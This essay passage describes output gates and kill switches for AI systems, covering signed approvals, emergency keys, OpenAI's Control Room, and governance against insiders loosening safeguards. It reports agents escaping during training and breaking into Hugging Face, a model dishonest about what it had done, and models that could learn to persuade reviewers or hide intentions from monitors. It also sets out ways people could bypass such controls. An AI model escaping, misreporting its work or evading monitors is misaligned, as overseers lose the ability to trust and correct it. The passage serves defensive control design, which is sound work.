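An engineer with the right password could still ignore these rules. *Digital signatures* make that harder. The gate signs each adjustment it approves with a secret key, and the computers that control the pumps check the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to create signatures. If those computers reject every adjustment without a valid signature, neither the AI nor the operations department can send the pumps an adjustment that the gate has not approved.

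The signature should cover the adjustment, the plant, an expiry time, a single-use serial number, and the versions of the specification and world model that the gate used. Otherwise someone could reuse yesterday's approval, send it to a different plant, or rely on a limit that the authority has since tightened.

Operations must not hold the secret key. The usual solution is to keep it in a *hardware security module*, a device that signs data without revealing the key. But a person who controls the gate's software can still get unsafe adjustments signed by changing the software to submit them. The module should therefore sign only for an approved version of the gate, and each new version should require two approvals, one of them from the technical authority.

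The same rule has to cover the public key stored at the plants. An engineer who could replace it with their own could sign any adjustment and bypass the gate. An administrator with power over the whole system could get round these controls alone, so the company has to divide that power as well.

Operators still need a way to run the pumps by hand when the AI or the gate breaks down, but they could also use it to enter settings the gate has rejected. The company could have software compare manual changes with recent rejections and report close matches to the authority. Some matches would be innocent, since a good operator and a good AI will often choose the same setting.

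People outside a company have a harder problem because they cannot see whether it runs its gate at all. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) considers a careless or dishonest developer who claims to use a public guardrail but skips it or runs an altered version. The goal is to let a user verify that the declared guardrail ran on a particular response, while the developer keeps the agent's workings private. A processor can help by signing a statement that identifies the code it is running. This evidence shows that the gate ran, but even an honest developer's gate may be weak.

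Digital signatures, hardware modules and two-person approval of software changes are in common use. Combining them to control an AI system's outputs is still a proposal. Under it, the system's delivery team could not sign those outputs, and a technical authority would have to approve every change to the gate. No major AI developer is publicly known to do this.

### Emergencies

One person on shift should be able to disconnect the AI, since running the plant by hand for an hour does little harm. Releasing a blocked output in an emergency should take two people, at least one of them from outside operations. Suppose a pipe bursts and the gate, whose world model does not include burst pipes, rejects the AI's plan to keep water flowing to a hospital. The two people could release the plan with a separate emergency key that works for one output and expires within the hour.

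Using the key should immediately alert the technical authority and open a review due within two working days. If the authority misses the deadline, the software can report this to the board. Disabling the emergency key instead would put the hospital at risk because of the authority's delay.

The company also has to define what counts as an emergency. A threat to life or to the water supply should qualify, but a missed savings target should not. If operations uses the emergency key thirty times in a month, either the specification is wrong or staff have started treating deadlines as emergencies, and the authority needs to find out which.

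### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI has built a control of this kind into its infrastructure. Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026, can cut off a research job's access to AI models. Each job registers with Control Room and receives an ID, which it must send with every request for model output. The *inference engine*, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room that the job still has permission and refuses the request if someone has ordered the job to stop.

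*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains why OpenAI put the check in the inference engines. Many teams write research jobs and change them often, so OpenAI could not rely on each job to shut itself down. The jobs' requests to the models pass through far fewer code paths. A stopped job's program may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model.

A stop takes up to 35 seconds to work because the engines store recent permissions to avoid checking every request with Control Room. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. At the water company's rate of 10,000 outputs a day, about four would get through in 35 seconds, but a large research job can produce far more in that time.

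The system also *fails closed*, meaning that the engines refuse all requests if they cannot reach Control Room, so nobody can keep a job running by crashing the service. But a fault in Control Room can also halt safe research, which gives researchers a reason to want engines that don't depend on it. CIOL reports that OpenAI continually searches for unauthorised engines that might bypass the check, but has published no independent security assessment or figures on how often it has stopped a job.

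Control Room checks whether a job has permission to continue, not whether a particular output meets a specification, so it is not a full output gate. It also covers only research, since OpenAI has other ways of taking down the models that serve ChatGPT users.

A researcher or an AI monitoring system can order a stop, which is sensible because a wrong stop usually only causes a delay. It is less clear who can let a stopped job resume, or whether the researcher could register it again under a new ID. A technical authority would need control over both resuming and re-registering jobs, since otherwise the team that wants the results can undo the stop.

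In the September incident, a faster kill switch would have helped only if someone had known that it was their job to use it. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's request to the outside chatbot, and a person acknowledged it about three minutes later, but the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as explaining that the run had not stopped automatically, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

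OpenAI had published a relevant rule a month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If the September alert belonged to that top category, the run went on for two hours longer than the rule allowed.

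Among the further rules OpenAI proposed at the end of September was one that would automatically pause a run if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This rule would not have stopped the September run, because someone acknowledged the alert within minutes. A better rule would pause the run unless a named person outside the research team records a reason to continue.

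Under the same proposals, several senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for each training run, and each would have a veto. Performance reviews for the leaders responsible for the run would also count safety, giving them a larger personal stake in avoiding an accident. OpenAI has begun to put the proposals into practice, and Control Room now requires an approved safety case for any research job in which an AI agent acts. But in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

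A stop button also depends on someone noticing the problem. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the monitors after studying the attack, so they may do less well against a different kind of attack.

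### Reviewers who rely on AI

When the gate rejects a complicated output, the AI that produced it may be the only one with a ready explanation of why it is safe. A tired reviewer with 15 minutes will be tempted to read that explanation first. Nurses' checks of medicines had the same weakness when the nurse doing the check was told beforehand what answer to expect.

The AI's account may also be wrong. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes an interview in which Saachi Jain of OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. Reviewers should therefore see the output and the requirement it failed, and record their own judgment, before reading the AI's explanation. This takes longer, which is another reason to reduce the number of appeals by fixing bad rules.

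The company should also avoid training the AI on which appeals succeeded, because an AI rewarded for winning appeals could learn to persuade reviewers instead of proposing safer adjustments. OpenAI's September proposals would similarly keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model could otherwise learn to hide its intentions from the monitors that read that reasoning.

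An AI reviewer could handle all 200 appeals in minutes. But if it resembles the system that made the proposals, it may miss the same problems, in which case its approval would add little. The authority can test for this by giving two AI checkers the same 1,000 unsafe outputs. Suppose each misses 50. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same output only two or three times. If they both miss the same 20, the second checker misses 40% of the unsafe outputs that get past the first, compared with 5% if their errors were unrelated.

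Letting the AI reviewer turn down appeals but not grant them would be safer. If it turned down 150 of the 200, people would have 50 left to review, which would take three reviewers a total of twelve and a half hours. Its mistakes would block some safe adjustments but could not release an unsafe one. Reviewers might treat the remaining 50 as already approved by the AI, so they should not know which appeals it had passed.

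The first layer of OpenAI's monitoring checks for patterns in a model's internal activity, and later layers use other models to read its reasoning and actions. Checkers that use different evidence are more likely to make different mistakes, but OpenAI hasn't published how often its layers fail together.

### Competitors without a gate

A company may object that a gate puts it at a disadvantage against competitors that have none. In the water example, the gate wrongly blocks 181 adjustments a day, or 1.8% of the total, so a competitor without one gains little. The objection is stronger if formal proof works for only two thirds of useful outputs, or if each check takes an hour.

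A developer could recover part of a gate's cost if customers can verify that the gate ran. A hospital or an insurer might pay more for an AI system with that evidence, or refuse to buy one without it. This incentive is weaker when an accident would mainly hurt people who are not customers.

InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reported in December 2026 that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed shared industry standards under which developers would prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They argued that common standards would keep careful companies from losing out, and pointed out that OpenAI had paused its own training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable rules. They did not say how the standards would be enforced.

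Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could require members to publish how often they override their gates and loosen their specifications, which would let outsiders see whether competition was weakening these safeguards. But if the companies control the body, the schedule owners will write the requirements, and they may all find a low standard convenient.

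### A chief executive who wants a different answer

None of these controls stops a chief executive from dismissing the head of the technical authority and appointing someone more compliant. The new head's approvals would be valid, and the gate's software would accept them.

A waiting period would help. The system could reject a new head's approvals for 30 days and notify the board of the change on the first day. Meanwhile, the deputy could keep the gate running but not loosen it. The chief executive would then have no reason to replace the head to meet a deadline a week away, but might still have one if the deadline were six months away.

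The company could also require two of three people, one of them from outside the company, to approve any change to the gate. At OpenAI, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee would be a better choice for one of these places than the company's Safety Advisory Group, because the company's leadership appoints that group. An outside assessor such as METR could take another. But OpenAI chooses its assessors, so it could replace one that refused too often unless the assessor's contract prevented this.

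A chief executive could still order engineers to rebuild the pump controllers so that they no longer check signatures. Several people would have to do the work, and any of them could refuse or report it. OpenAI's September proposals recommend storing records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter. If the water company kept its gate's records this way and sent the regulator a daily copy, the regulator would see within a day that signed approvals had stopped while the pumps kept running.
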